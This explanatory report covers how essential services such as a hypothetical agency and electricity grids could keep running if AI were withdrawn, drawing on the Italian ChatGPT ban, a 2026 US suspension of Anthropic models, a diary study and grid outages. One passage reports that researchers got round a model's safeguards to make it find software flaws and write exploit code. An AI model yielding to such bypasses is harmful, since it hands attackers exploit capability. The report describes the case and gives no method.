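# Running critical services at human speed after AI is withdrawn

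## What running in a degraded mode means

A degraded mode is a planned way of running a service below its normal level when something it depends on is missing. Hospitals, airports, banks and power companies have such plans for equipment failures, staff shortages and storms. Many of them now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to screen payments, forecast demand, read scans or plan routes. They could lose it if a government ordered a system out of use, an operator stopped trusting it, or a supplier cut off access. After such a withdrawal, the service would have to run at human speed, the rate at which trained people can make the necessary decisions with non-AI tools. Whether that is fast enough depends partly on how many decisions are needed and partly on how much worse a service people can tolerate.

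### Graceful and brittle failure

A café whose oven fails can run in a degraded mode, staying open with fewer dishes, if the owner keeps a cold menu for such days. Aviation uses the term a little more broadly. *Degraded Modes of Operation* (2025), an entry in the online air safety library SKYbrary, applies it to any reduced level of service that follows an equipment outage, a staff shortage or procedures that no longer work. Losing AI can mean an outage and a staff shortage at once, since the people who used to do its work may have left years earlier.

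*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023), a German Aerospace Center survey of the vocabulary of critical infrastructure, defines graceful degradability as the ability to lose performance slowly, instead of abruptly, once a disruption exceeds what the system can cope with. An office building on its backup generator degrades gracefully because the lights dim and the lifts slow down, but people can still get to their desks. A brittle system collapses suddenly when a disruption pushes it past a threshold. A car engine with a worn timing belt is brittle in this sense, because it runs at full power, with no warning to the driver, until the belt snaps and it stops. A long record of good service is therefore poor evidence that a system can run degraded.

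*Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a literature review on air traffic control by Edwards and Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a stricter definition. A system degrades gracefully only if it stays safe until demand has fallen to a level that its reduced capability can handle. Automation allows more aircraft into a sector than a controller could otherwise manage, so Edwards and Lee ask whether the controller could handle that traffic by hand if the automation failed at a busy moment. The same concern applies wherever AI has increased the volume of work as well as doing it, because people would have to take over a workload that people have never handled.

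### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose cases arrive at a rate of A a day, and N people each clear r cases a day. Their combined throughput, the number of cases the service handles in a given time, is N × r. The backlog then changes each day by

A − N × r

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 applications a day, and an AI system decides them. When the system is withdrawn, the agency has 30 trained people, who can each clear 50 cases in an eight-hour day at just under ten minutes a case. Together they clear 1,500 a day, so the backlog grows by 8,500 a day and reaches 59,500 after a week. Someone who applies at the end of that week and waits in turn will get an answer in about 40 days, and each day's delay in applying adds nearly six days to the wait. A queue can recover from a busy morning, but the wait grows without limit as long as daily applications (A) exceed the number the staff can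 clear (N × r).

Managers can close the gap by rationing demand, narrowing the scope, lowering the service level, or adding people or time. The table shows how much each change would have to achieve on its own to close the agency's gap.

| Way of closing the gap | What changes | What the agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ration demand | How many users the service admits, or how much each one gets | Accept 1,500 cases a day and turn away 85 per cent |
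| Narrow the scope | Which tasks or products continue | Drop the tasks that produce 85 per cent of the work |
| Lower the service level | Speed, accuracy or availability | Clear 333 cases per person a day, at 86 seconds each |
| Add people or time | Staff numbers or hours | Put 200 trained people on the work, up from 30 |

Each has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Rationing needs a rule that takes almost no staff time to apply. If staff spent one minute deciding whether to admit each of the 10,000 applicants, the sorting alone would occupy about 21 of the 30 people. The rule therefore has to sort cases before they reach staff, for example by date of birth or type of account. Electricity companies ration this way when they shed load, cutting off some demand to keep the rest of the system running.

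Narrowing the scope means dropping some tasks so that the others can continue. How much this helps depends on the staff time the dropped tasks would have taken, not on the number of cases. An agency that drops 8,500 easy applications and keeps the 1,500 hard ones has not solved its problem if each hard one takes half an hour, because 30 people can clear only 480 of them a day.

Lowering the service level often adds to the backlog it was meant to reduce. Staff who hurry make more mistakes, and some of those lead to complaints or repeat applications. If one in five of those 86-second decisions came back, 10,000 decisions a day would settle only 8,000 cases, and the backlog would grow by 2,000 a day.

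Extra people take time to find and train. Twelve-hour shifts would raise the agency's output from 1,500 cases a day to 2,250 at best, before allowing for fatigue. If 170 recruits needed 30 days of training, 255,000 cases would be waiting when they started, and a staff of 200 would only keep the backlog from growing. To clear it within the next 60 days, the agency would need 285 people. Recruits are also likely to be slower. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes in its *Human factors* guidance on workload that experienced operators may have strategies for coping with heavy demands that inexperienced staff lack. It also asks employers to assess workload for emergencies as well as for normal running, and to consider moving tasks between team members or shifts.

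In practice managers would combine the four. If s is the share of the work that stays in scope and q the share of that work which the service admits, the backlog stops growing once

A × s × q ≤ N × r

The agency could drop 40 per cent of its work, leaving 6,000 cases a day, and accept half of those, leaving 3,000. Forty people could then keep up by clearing 75 cases each, at a little over six minutes a case. None of these changes looks extreme on its own, but together they leave seven in ten of the original applications unanswered.

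People under pressure make cuts like these whether or not anyone has planned them. *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences*, a short article by the safety researcher Hollnagel, lists how people cope with more information than they can process: they leave things out, work less precisely, let items queue, filter, sort into cruder categories and pass work to others. Most of these are small-scale versions of the agency's options. A degraded mode differs in that someone with a view of the whole service has chosen the cuts beforehand, so tired employees don't each have to make them alone.

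Choosing them beforehand requires defining minimum service, the level below which a service no longer does its essential job. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal means of halting AI by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, suggests that minimum service should be enough for hospitals to triage patients, banks to authorise payments and utilities to keep water flowing, with the exact level set sector by sector. Operators also need an impact tolerance, the longest or worst disruption that they have decided in advance they can tolerate. Whether the agency could accept answering three applications in ten depends on what the applications are for.

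### The automation that could stay

A service that stops using AI can keep its other automation. A mechanical governor, which keeps an engine at a steady speed with spinning weights that close a valve as the engine speeds up, contains no AI. The same is true of a rule that a programmer wrote to hold every payment above a fixed sum. Scheduling software that finds the cheapest plan by long-established mathematical methods could probably stay too, although the line between AI and other software is less clear in that case.

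The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software by whether they infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people, classical heuristics such as a chess program that scores positions by a preset formula, and very simple predictors, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. They also exclude systems that speed up established optimisation methods, including some that use machine learning.

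Other parts of the guidelines point the opposite way. The Commission lists search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, and it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI even though human specialists supplied their knowledge. It treats many years of use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, objected that the length of use should be irrelevant. The objection seems right for a definition based on what a system does. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

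The dispute matters to operators because every tool that stays reduces the work that reaches people. If fixed rules could safely settle 6,000 of the agency's 10,000 daily applications, staff would face the other 4,000 and the backlog would grow by 2,500 a day. If a ban removed the rules along with the AI, the backlog would grow by 8,500 a day.

### Fallbacks and classes of dependency

A fallback replaces the normal system when it becomes unavailable. It may be another AI model, conventional software or people. Another model can keep throughput close to normal if the withdrawal doesn't cover it. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not separate those users from the rest. A customer with a second supplier could have switched, but that would not be possible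 under an order against AI in general. Perez also describes a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would consider requiring operators to be able to move to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version of a model is still AI, so a service could comply with such a rule and still have no fallback in a general withdrawal.

Conventional software runs at machine speed but copes badly with cases its programmers did not foresee. People handle unusual cases better but are by far the slowest option. It often makes sense to use rules for the routine work and staff for the rest. This arrangement cut the agency's daily gap to 2,500.

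In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a framework for financial firms, University of Oxford computer scientist Shelby (2026) sorts a firm's dependencies on AI by what would happen if it lost them. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could revert, within its impact tolerance, to a reduced or non-AI path such as manual work or a fixed-rule engine. It is irreducible if no viable fallback exists, so the service would stop if the AI were lost.

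A firm's dependency on AI can change class even if the AI stays the same. In one of Shelby's invented cases, a bank uses an AI assistant for first-line customer questions and keeps a staffed contact centre that could take the full volume. The dependency is degradable only as long as managers don't shrink the contact centre. In another, a firm replaces the rules engine that monitors its transactions with a machine-learning model. If it scraps the old engine and keeps no equivalent, the dependency is irreducible. Shelby therefore treats a fallback without staff or current skills as fictional, whatever the firm's register shows.

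The classes also shift with the kind of withdrawal, a point that Shelby's definitions leave open. If a bank can switch to another supplier's model, its dependency is substitutable when one supplier fails. Under a general ban, the same dependency becomes degradable, or irreducible if the bank has no rules engine and no trained staff. The class can also change with the length of the withdrawal. A contact centre on overtime may absorb a week's extra calls but fail after three months, which would make the dependency degradable for a week and irreducible for a year.

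AI can also fail without stopping, which complicates the switch to human work. Shelby gives the example of a credit model whose applicants gradually change as the firm enters a new market. The model still scores every application on time, but more and more of the scores are wrong, and monitors that only check whether the system is running show no fault. Managers may then start the fallback late, and staff would begin with a substantial backlog of bad decisions to review on top of each day's new applications.

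### What outages of other kinds can show

Few operators have had to run an essential service after taking AI out of it. Most of the evidence about human speed comes from software failures, cyberattacks and fuel shortages, when people had to handle flights, patients or payments without their usual machines. These episodes provide real values for N and r, but they are weaker evidence about a withdrawal of AI, mainly because they end differently.

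Outages are usually short. If the invented agency lost its AI for one day, 8,500 cases would be waiting the next morning, and a restored system that could decide 12,000 a day would clear them in just over four days while also handling new ones. Its managers could sensibly let the queue grow, ask for double shifts and postpone anything optional. These measures rely on normal service returning soon, which may not happen after a withdrawal.

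Contingency planning assumes a return to normal operations. The stages in SKYbrary's *Contingency Lifecycle* (2025) run from normal operations through emergency, degraded modes, service continuity and recovery, and back to normal operations. Mentges and colleagues report that most studies define recovery as a return to a normal state. They prefer "a normal or desired state", which allows for a service to settle at a different level from before. That wording suits a withdrawal of AI better, since someone would have to decide what the new normal is. They also discuss "press disturbances", which are lasting stresses, and argue that a system has to change when such a stress is too strong to absorb.

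Outside help can also be harder to get when AI is withdrawn. A hospital under cyberattack can send ambulances to its neighbours while the software supplier's engineers work on a fix. But when many organisations share one AI supplier, they lose it together, as Shelby warns in discussing how few firms provide the leading models, so the neighbouring hospitals are short of capacity too.

The human fallback also weakens over time. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the judgement and expertise that an organisation loses by adopting AI. Organisations often expect these to return by themselves once the system is gone, but they may find that they have too few skilled staff, have lost unwritten know-how and have little confidence in their own decisions. The argument is based on earlier research into automation, some of it four decades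 old. If it is right, a team that coped well with a weekend outage soon after automation might cope much worse ten years later.

Some differences make outages look worse than a withdrawal would be. A cyberattack can take away patient records, telephones and ordinary databases along with any AI, and it comes without notice. A government that ordered AI out of use could give months of warning and would leave the databases running. Staff who have lost every system and are working on paper are likely to be slower than staff who have lost only the AI. A long withdrawal also allows time to recruit, retrain and rebuild the old rules engine, which a short outage does not.

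## What happened when AI was switched off

Governments have at least twice cut large numbers of people off from an AI model they were using. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and a US order took Anthropic's newest models offline for 19 days in June 2026. Researchers later estimated how much software developers lost in each episode. In a third, smaller case, ten people in South Korea gave up language models for four working days and kept diaries. None of the researchers studied an essential service, but in all three cases people lost AI while they still had working electricity, records and telephones.

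### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations, for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers had found that they could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

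On Friday 12 June, US officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. Anthropic did not, and a written directive arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost Fable 5. Operators relying on the model had less than five hours between the directive and the loss of service, on a Friday evening, with no date for its return. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

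The directive covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but everybody lost both models because the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company's other models stayed available. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the technology research firm Forrester, points out that a supplier able to sort its customers by citizenship would not have had to suspend everyone. American users would then have kept access, but a hospital in Milan would still have lost it. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, as Perez notes, so operators had little basis for judging how long the ban would last.

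Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

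People described the harm in strong terms at the time but gave no figures. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "deeply jarring" for developers. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reported that about 100 security leaders demanded a reversal, arguing that the ban disarmed the people who defend computer systems. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a British critic who wrote that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model. Forrester thought large companies were unlikely to be substantially affected, since the models were three days old and most companies had not yet built anything important on them.

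The only measured result supports Forrester. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers there propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which someone merges if the change is good enough. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same dates, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

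The Fable 5 users switched within a day. Before the ban, 82 per cent of their pull requests listed Fable 5 as the model that had helped, and during it 75 per cent listed Opus 4.8. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The developers did not slow down, opening 5.0 pull requests a day each during the ban, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release.

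The merge rate is a weak test of a model. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers were already merging about 93 per cent of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors did 95 per cent of the merges themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. After access returned, only 27 per cent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. Many developers may not have missed it, although cost could also have contributed, since Anthropic began charging usage credits for the model on 8 July.

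The dependency was substitutable, in Shelby's terms. The fallback was another AI model from the same supplier, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and nobody had to write code without AI. The study is good evidence about swapping one model for another, but it doesn't give a value for r, the rate at which a person clears cases without AI. Forrester's advice also covers only switching between models. It tells companies to build software that can redirect work between suppliers, test fallback models in advance and list every process tied to a single named model.

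The ban was also too short, and its end too uncertain, for anyone to rebuild a manual process. If a manager had started recruiting on Monday 15 June, and the recruits had needed the 30 days of training assumed for the invented agency in the previous section, they would have been ready on 15 July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Waiting was the sensible choice, but it would have been a serious mistake if the ban had lasted a year.

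Courts can add to the uncertainty. *Who pulls the plug*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government gave the company a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive. An operator that had hired staff to replace Claude would then have been paying people it no longer needed.

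### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The Italian case came closer to a general withdrawal, because ChatGPT had few rivals in early 2023. On 31 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the regulator's concerns.

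Two teams have used the ban to estimate how much ChatGPT helped programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the ban was still in force, and replaced it a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, covers a much longer period. All three papers compare GitHub users in Italy with users in other European countries, again using difference-in-differences.

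| Study | Users, all countries | Compared with | Period | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | The first two working days of the ban, then the next three | Whether a user published a software release that day |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | Whether a user did any productive work that day |
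| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of new projects, code changes and pull requests a week |

The abstract of the first version reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent over the first two working days. This is a poor summary of the ban's effect because the figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program for others to install, which are rare. On a given day, about 2.4 per cent of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Developers with no listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure, and the fall in releases was no longer significant over the next three working days.

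In the second version Kreitmeir and Raschky found that experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose too. The gain in activity shrank after that. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to complex programming questions, and that beginners needed more time to find and correct the errors.

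Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse for beginners. Italian developers did 6.4 per cent less work during the ban, and novices, defined as the quarter with the newest accounts, did 15.2 per cent less. More experienced developers showed no significant change. The overall loss was about 8 per cent in the first week, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. Only the first week's loss was significant at the 5 per cent level.

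Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the study periods. They argue that software work runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, and that four days are too few to capture them. But their own largest weekly fall came in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the length of the period can't be the whole explanation. The way of counting may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, so one change to the code counted as much as twenty, while Bonabi and colleagues added up every change. A beginner who worked on a project on more days but made fewer changes in total would look more productive by the first measure and less productive by the second. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that their results held with other measures of output, so the way of counting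 may not explain the disagreement either. For a ban lasting weeks, the longer study is the better guide, if only because it covers the whole ban.

The teams also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, had launched a few weeks earlier and were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. The specific dates make their account more convincing. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, did remain available. To see whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5 per cent in the first group and 8.5 per cent in the second, a difference small enough to be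 due to chance, and they concluded that few people had switched.

Some Italians got around the ban. OpenAI enforced it with a basic block by location, which a virtual private network (VPN) defeats by making the user appear to be in another country. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported the rush to install them, and the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper found more Google searches for VPNs and more use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether this had distorted their estimate by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet, and the result barely changed. That assumption is doubtful, given how fast people seem to have reacted. Anyone who evaded the ban still had ChatGPT, so the loss from a ban that nobody could evade would probably have been more than 6.4 per cent. A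 supervised bank or hospital could hardly run its daily work through a VPN to reach a forbidden system.

The average also includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the developers had used it, the loss per user would have been about 19 per cent. That would be closer to the results of controlled trials, in which researchers decide who gets the tool. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and generally lower gains in natural experiments such as the Italian ban.

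### Four working days without language models

Counts of code changes can't show which tasks people decided not to start. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users of language models in South Korea. The researchers had recruited 11 but dropped one who did not follow the rules. Six of the ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The ten agreed to do without language models for four consecutive working days and to write at least five diary entries a day, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

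Participants slowed down most noticeably when searching for information. People who were used to asking a chatbot now had to think up search terms, try them and piece the results together, and they often underestimated how long a task would take. The English teacher spent so much longer finding materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. One graduate student put work off until the study was over and stopped perfecting the English in emails to her professor. An undergraduate gave up organising information that she would usually have passed to a model. Most were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would burden them, although two who did ask found the help more useful than a model's answer.

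These are much the same responses that Hollnagel lists for people with more information than they can process, and here too each person chose them alone. A manager would have had trouble spotting them, because the emails still went out and the abandoned tasks left no trace. The participants also described benefits. They understood their work better, felt it was more their own, and thought harder about which tasks mattered because they could no longer do them all.

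Ten people, all heavy users who had volunteered, are too few to estimate how common any of this is. They also knew that the models would be back within days, so they could easily postpone work. The undergraduate said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. People who can't do their work without AI have good reason to avoid a study like this, so its participants probably coped better than heavy users in general would.

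### Services with no human process left

Nearly all the people in these studies were still at their desks and could still do most of their work. The studies measured how much a worker loses when a tool disappears, which can be small even when the tool is useful. A service in which AI makes the decisions by itself would lose far more. In one version of the invented agency, 200 people use AI as an assistant and together decide 10,000 applications a day. If they lost 6.4 per cent of their output, as the Italian developers did, the backlog would grow by 640 applications a day, and a little over half an hour of overtime each would clear it. In the original version, the AI decides everything, and losing it would add 8,500 applications a day to the backlog.

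The two bans also came early, three days after Fable 5's release and about four months after ChatGPT's. Programmers had little time to lose old skills, and employers had little time to cut staff. The ten participants in the diary study used language models in their daily work, and all of them said that this had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself a developer who could not even catch a bug. The 6.4 per cent from Italy is therefore more likely to be a lower limit than a typical figure for an organisation that has relied on AI for years, particularly as current models do much more of the work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

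An operator could get a better figure for its own service by deliberately repeating the diary study. It could turn off the AI in one office for a few ordinary working days, with the system ready to resume, and count the cases that staff finish, postpone and drop. If nobody in the office is willing to try this, the dependency on AI probably can't be reduced any more.

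## Electricity grids

A grid operator that switches off its AI for a few days can't let work pile up and clear it later, as an office can. Customers use electricity at the moment power stations and batteries supply it, so a shortfall blacks out some of them within seconds or minutes. But people stopped controlling the fastest parts of the grid by hand generations ago, and most of the machines that took over are simple ones that can keep running without AI.

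### Balancing from seconds to days

The large generators on a grid turn in step with one another, at a speed that corresponds to 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers take more power than the generators receive from steam, gas or water, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down together. Engineers call this store of energy inertia. It sets how fast the frequency drops at first:

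fall in frequency per second = normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If a 1 gigawatt (GW) power station failed on a hypothetical 50 Hz grid carrying 40 GW, with 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its spinning machines, the frequency would fall by 0.125 Hz in the first second. At that rate it would reach 49 Hz in eight seconds, which is barely enough time for a controller to pick up the telephone. Relays in continental Europe start cutting customers off at 49 Hz.

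When grid frequency falls, each generator's governor opens a valve as its own machine slows, without waiting for an outside signal. The governors stop the fall but leave the frequency slightly low, and a control-centre computer then corrects it. Every few seconds, this automatic generation control does a calculation short enough to work out on paper. It compares the power crossing the area's borders with the schedule, adds a term for the frequency error, and signals selected plants to raise or lower output.

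Every few minutes, dispatch software calculates how much each plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line. Operators choose which plants to start a day ahead, since a large steam plant can take many hours to warm up. Both tasks rely on long-established optimisation methods, most of which the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition of AI. Scheduling also needs a forecast, where AI has its clearest role.

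| Time scale | What keeps the balance | How it works | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Inertia and governors | Physics and a fixed response to frequency | None needed |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | A fixed formula | None needed |
| Every few minutes | Dispatch | Established optimisation | Short-term forecasts, possibly faster calculation |
| A day ahead | Scheduling | Established optimisation, using forecasts | Forecasts |

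### What the AI does

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), describes the grid operator's tools in unusual detail. ERCOT balances about 90 per cent of the state's demand, with some 1,250 generating units. In August 2025 it was using machine learning to forecast how much charge the grid's batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would draw. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week hour by hour. ERCOT was also developing a tool to trace odd market prices to faulty data, because its fixed rules had missed some errors for more than six months.

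ERCOT listed most other applications as possibilities. One was speeding up the calculation that finds a dispatch able to survive the loss of a line or plant. The conventional calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time. Another was using language models to recommend emergency actions, including load shedding. ERCOT said uptake was slow partly because it is hard to explain a model's results to the engineers who have to trust them.

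Developers have since brought AI closer to the work of control-room operators. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool that ranks control-room alarms by urgency and answers operators' questions about them in plain English. The US Department of Energy is funding AI to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Slides by Choi, from a US national laboratory, still describe the AI as assisting the operator and taking over repetitive tasks.

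Local utilities use AI mostly for work away from the control desk. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. In September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission decided to require reports on such uses twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The regulators see a risk in "growing dependency" (quoted in Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). A utility that lost these tools would find faults more slowly after a storm and answer fewer calls, but its customers would still have power.

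In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. They expect it to gradually displace workers and leave people fewer chances to step in. ERCOT's 2025 list doesn't show a grid that would fail without AI, although it covers only one operator and may miss AI used in forecasts from outside companies. The warning about displaced workers is harder to dismiss. In Shelby's terms, an operator's dependency on AI forecasts is degradable as long as somebody maintains the older methods, and an alarm assistant is degradable as long as controllers can still read raw alarms.

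### Running by telephone

Grid companies have studied a much harsher loss than the loss of AI. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), published by the North American Transmission Forum, a group of transmission companies, covers how they would cope if their main and backup control computers both failed across several regions for several days. A survey ranked eleven capabilities by importance, with voice links to other organisations first, internal voice links second, and load and wind forecasting last.

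That ranking is reassuring about AI, but it applies to an emergency lasting days, when controllers can assume that each day will be much like the last. Over a year without good forecasts, the cost would add up.

Without the computers, operators would fall back on fixed schedules. Each plant would produce an agreed amount each hour and change it only when a dispatcher telephoned. A few fast-responding plants would adjust their output to keep the grid's frequency steady. Staff would drive to substations, phone in meter readings and work the switches by hand. NATF calls a person doing this a "human remote terminal unit", after the device that normally sends the readings. Because dispatchers couldn't see the whole grid at once, they would also keep larger reserves, load the lines more lightly and limit wind and solar output, which varies with the weather.

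Calling every plant would take too long. If ten dispatchers each spent two minutes on a call, one round of calls to 1,250 units would take more than four hours. If they called only the 100 largest and left the others on fixed schedules, a round would take 20 minutes. NATF expects this way of working to be less reliable and impossible to sustain indefinitely, partly because the people sent to substations would also be needed to repair the systems.

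Smaller failures of this kind have happened. NERC (2019), the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviewed seven control-system outages that began with a power supply failure. In all seven, operators lost some awareness of the grid. In one, staff at a switching centre followed their procedure and disconnected the normal supply for scheduled maintenance, but the automatic transfer switch to the backup failed. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a similar failure from 2023, when a company could not monitor or control several substations because it lost a fibre-optic link while its microwave backup was out for planned work.

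Governors and protective relays keep working without a control centre, so a grid can run through such an outage if nothing else goes wrong. The danger is greater when controllers don't know they have lost anything. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a NERC report on the collapse that cut off some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the alarm processor at the Ohio company FirstEnergy stopped working at 14:14. Its computer support staff found out 40 minutes later, when a second server failed. After 15:05 the company lost one line after another, and its controllers neither corrected the problem nor warned neighbouring grid operators. An AI tool that ranks alarms could also fail unnoticed, by putting the important alarm at the bottom of the list.

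### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the systems of Ukrainian distribution companies began opening switches remotely. They disconnected 30 substations at one company, Kyivoblenergo, for three hours (E-ISAC and SANS, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, 2016). Nearly 225,000 customers lost power across western Ukraine, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE.

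The attackers also targeted the companies' fallback systems. According to a paper by SEL, which makes grid protection equipment, they corrupted the firmware of substation devices, wrecked hard drives, turned off the backup power for the server room and telephones, and flooded the companies' phone lines with automated calls. Technicians drove to the substations and restored power by hand. SEL puts the loss at over 130 megawatts (MW) and the restoration time at six hours.

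Power returned before the control system did, and CCDCOE notes that the companies went on working under constraints afterwards. The episode is good evidence that people can run a distribution network by hand, provided that the switches have handles and the company still employs crews who know them. Official guidance on isolating control systems during an attack relies on the same ability. Manual operation was also easier because a few dozen substations need few decisions an hour. But the crews did not have to balance a grid, because the 130 MW was a tiny part of national demand and the rest of the country's generators and controllers carried on as usual.

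### The price of a worse forecast

If AI were withdrawn, grid operators would still have their phones, switches and dispatch software. They would mainly lose forecasting accuracy, which they can make up for with reserves, meaning plants or batteries kept ready to supply more power.

Suppose forecasts on the invented 40 GW grid have a standard error of 2 per cent, or 0.8 GW. An operator that covers three standard errors keeps 2.4 GW in reserve. If the fallback forecast has a standard error of 4 per cent, the operator would need 4.8 GW under the same rule. The extra reserve is equivalent to keeping six more 400 MW plants on standby.

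The grid operator could also keep the old reserve of 2.4 GW and accept more frequent shortfalls. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a reserve of three standard deviations falls short in about 12 hours a year. With the worse forecast, 2.4 GW covers only one and a half standard deviations and falls short in about 585 hours a year. Storms and heatwaves make large errors more common in practice than a bell curve implies.

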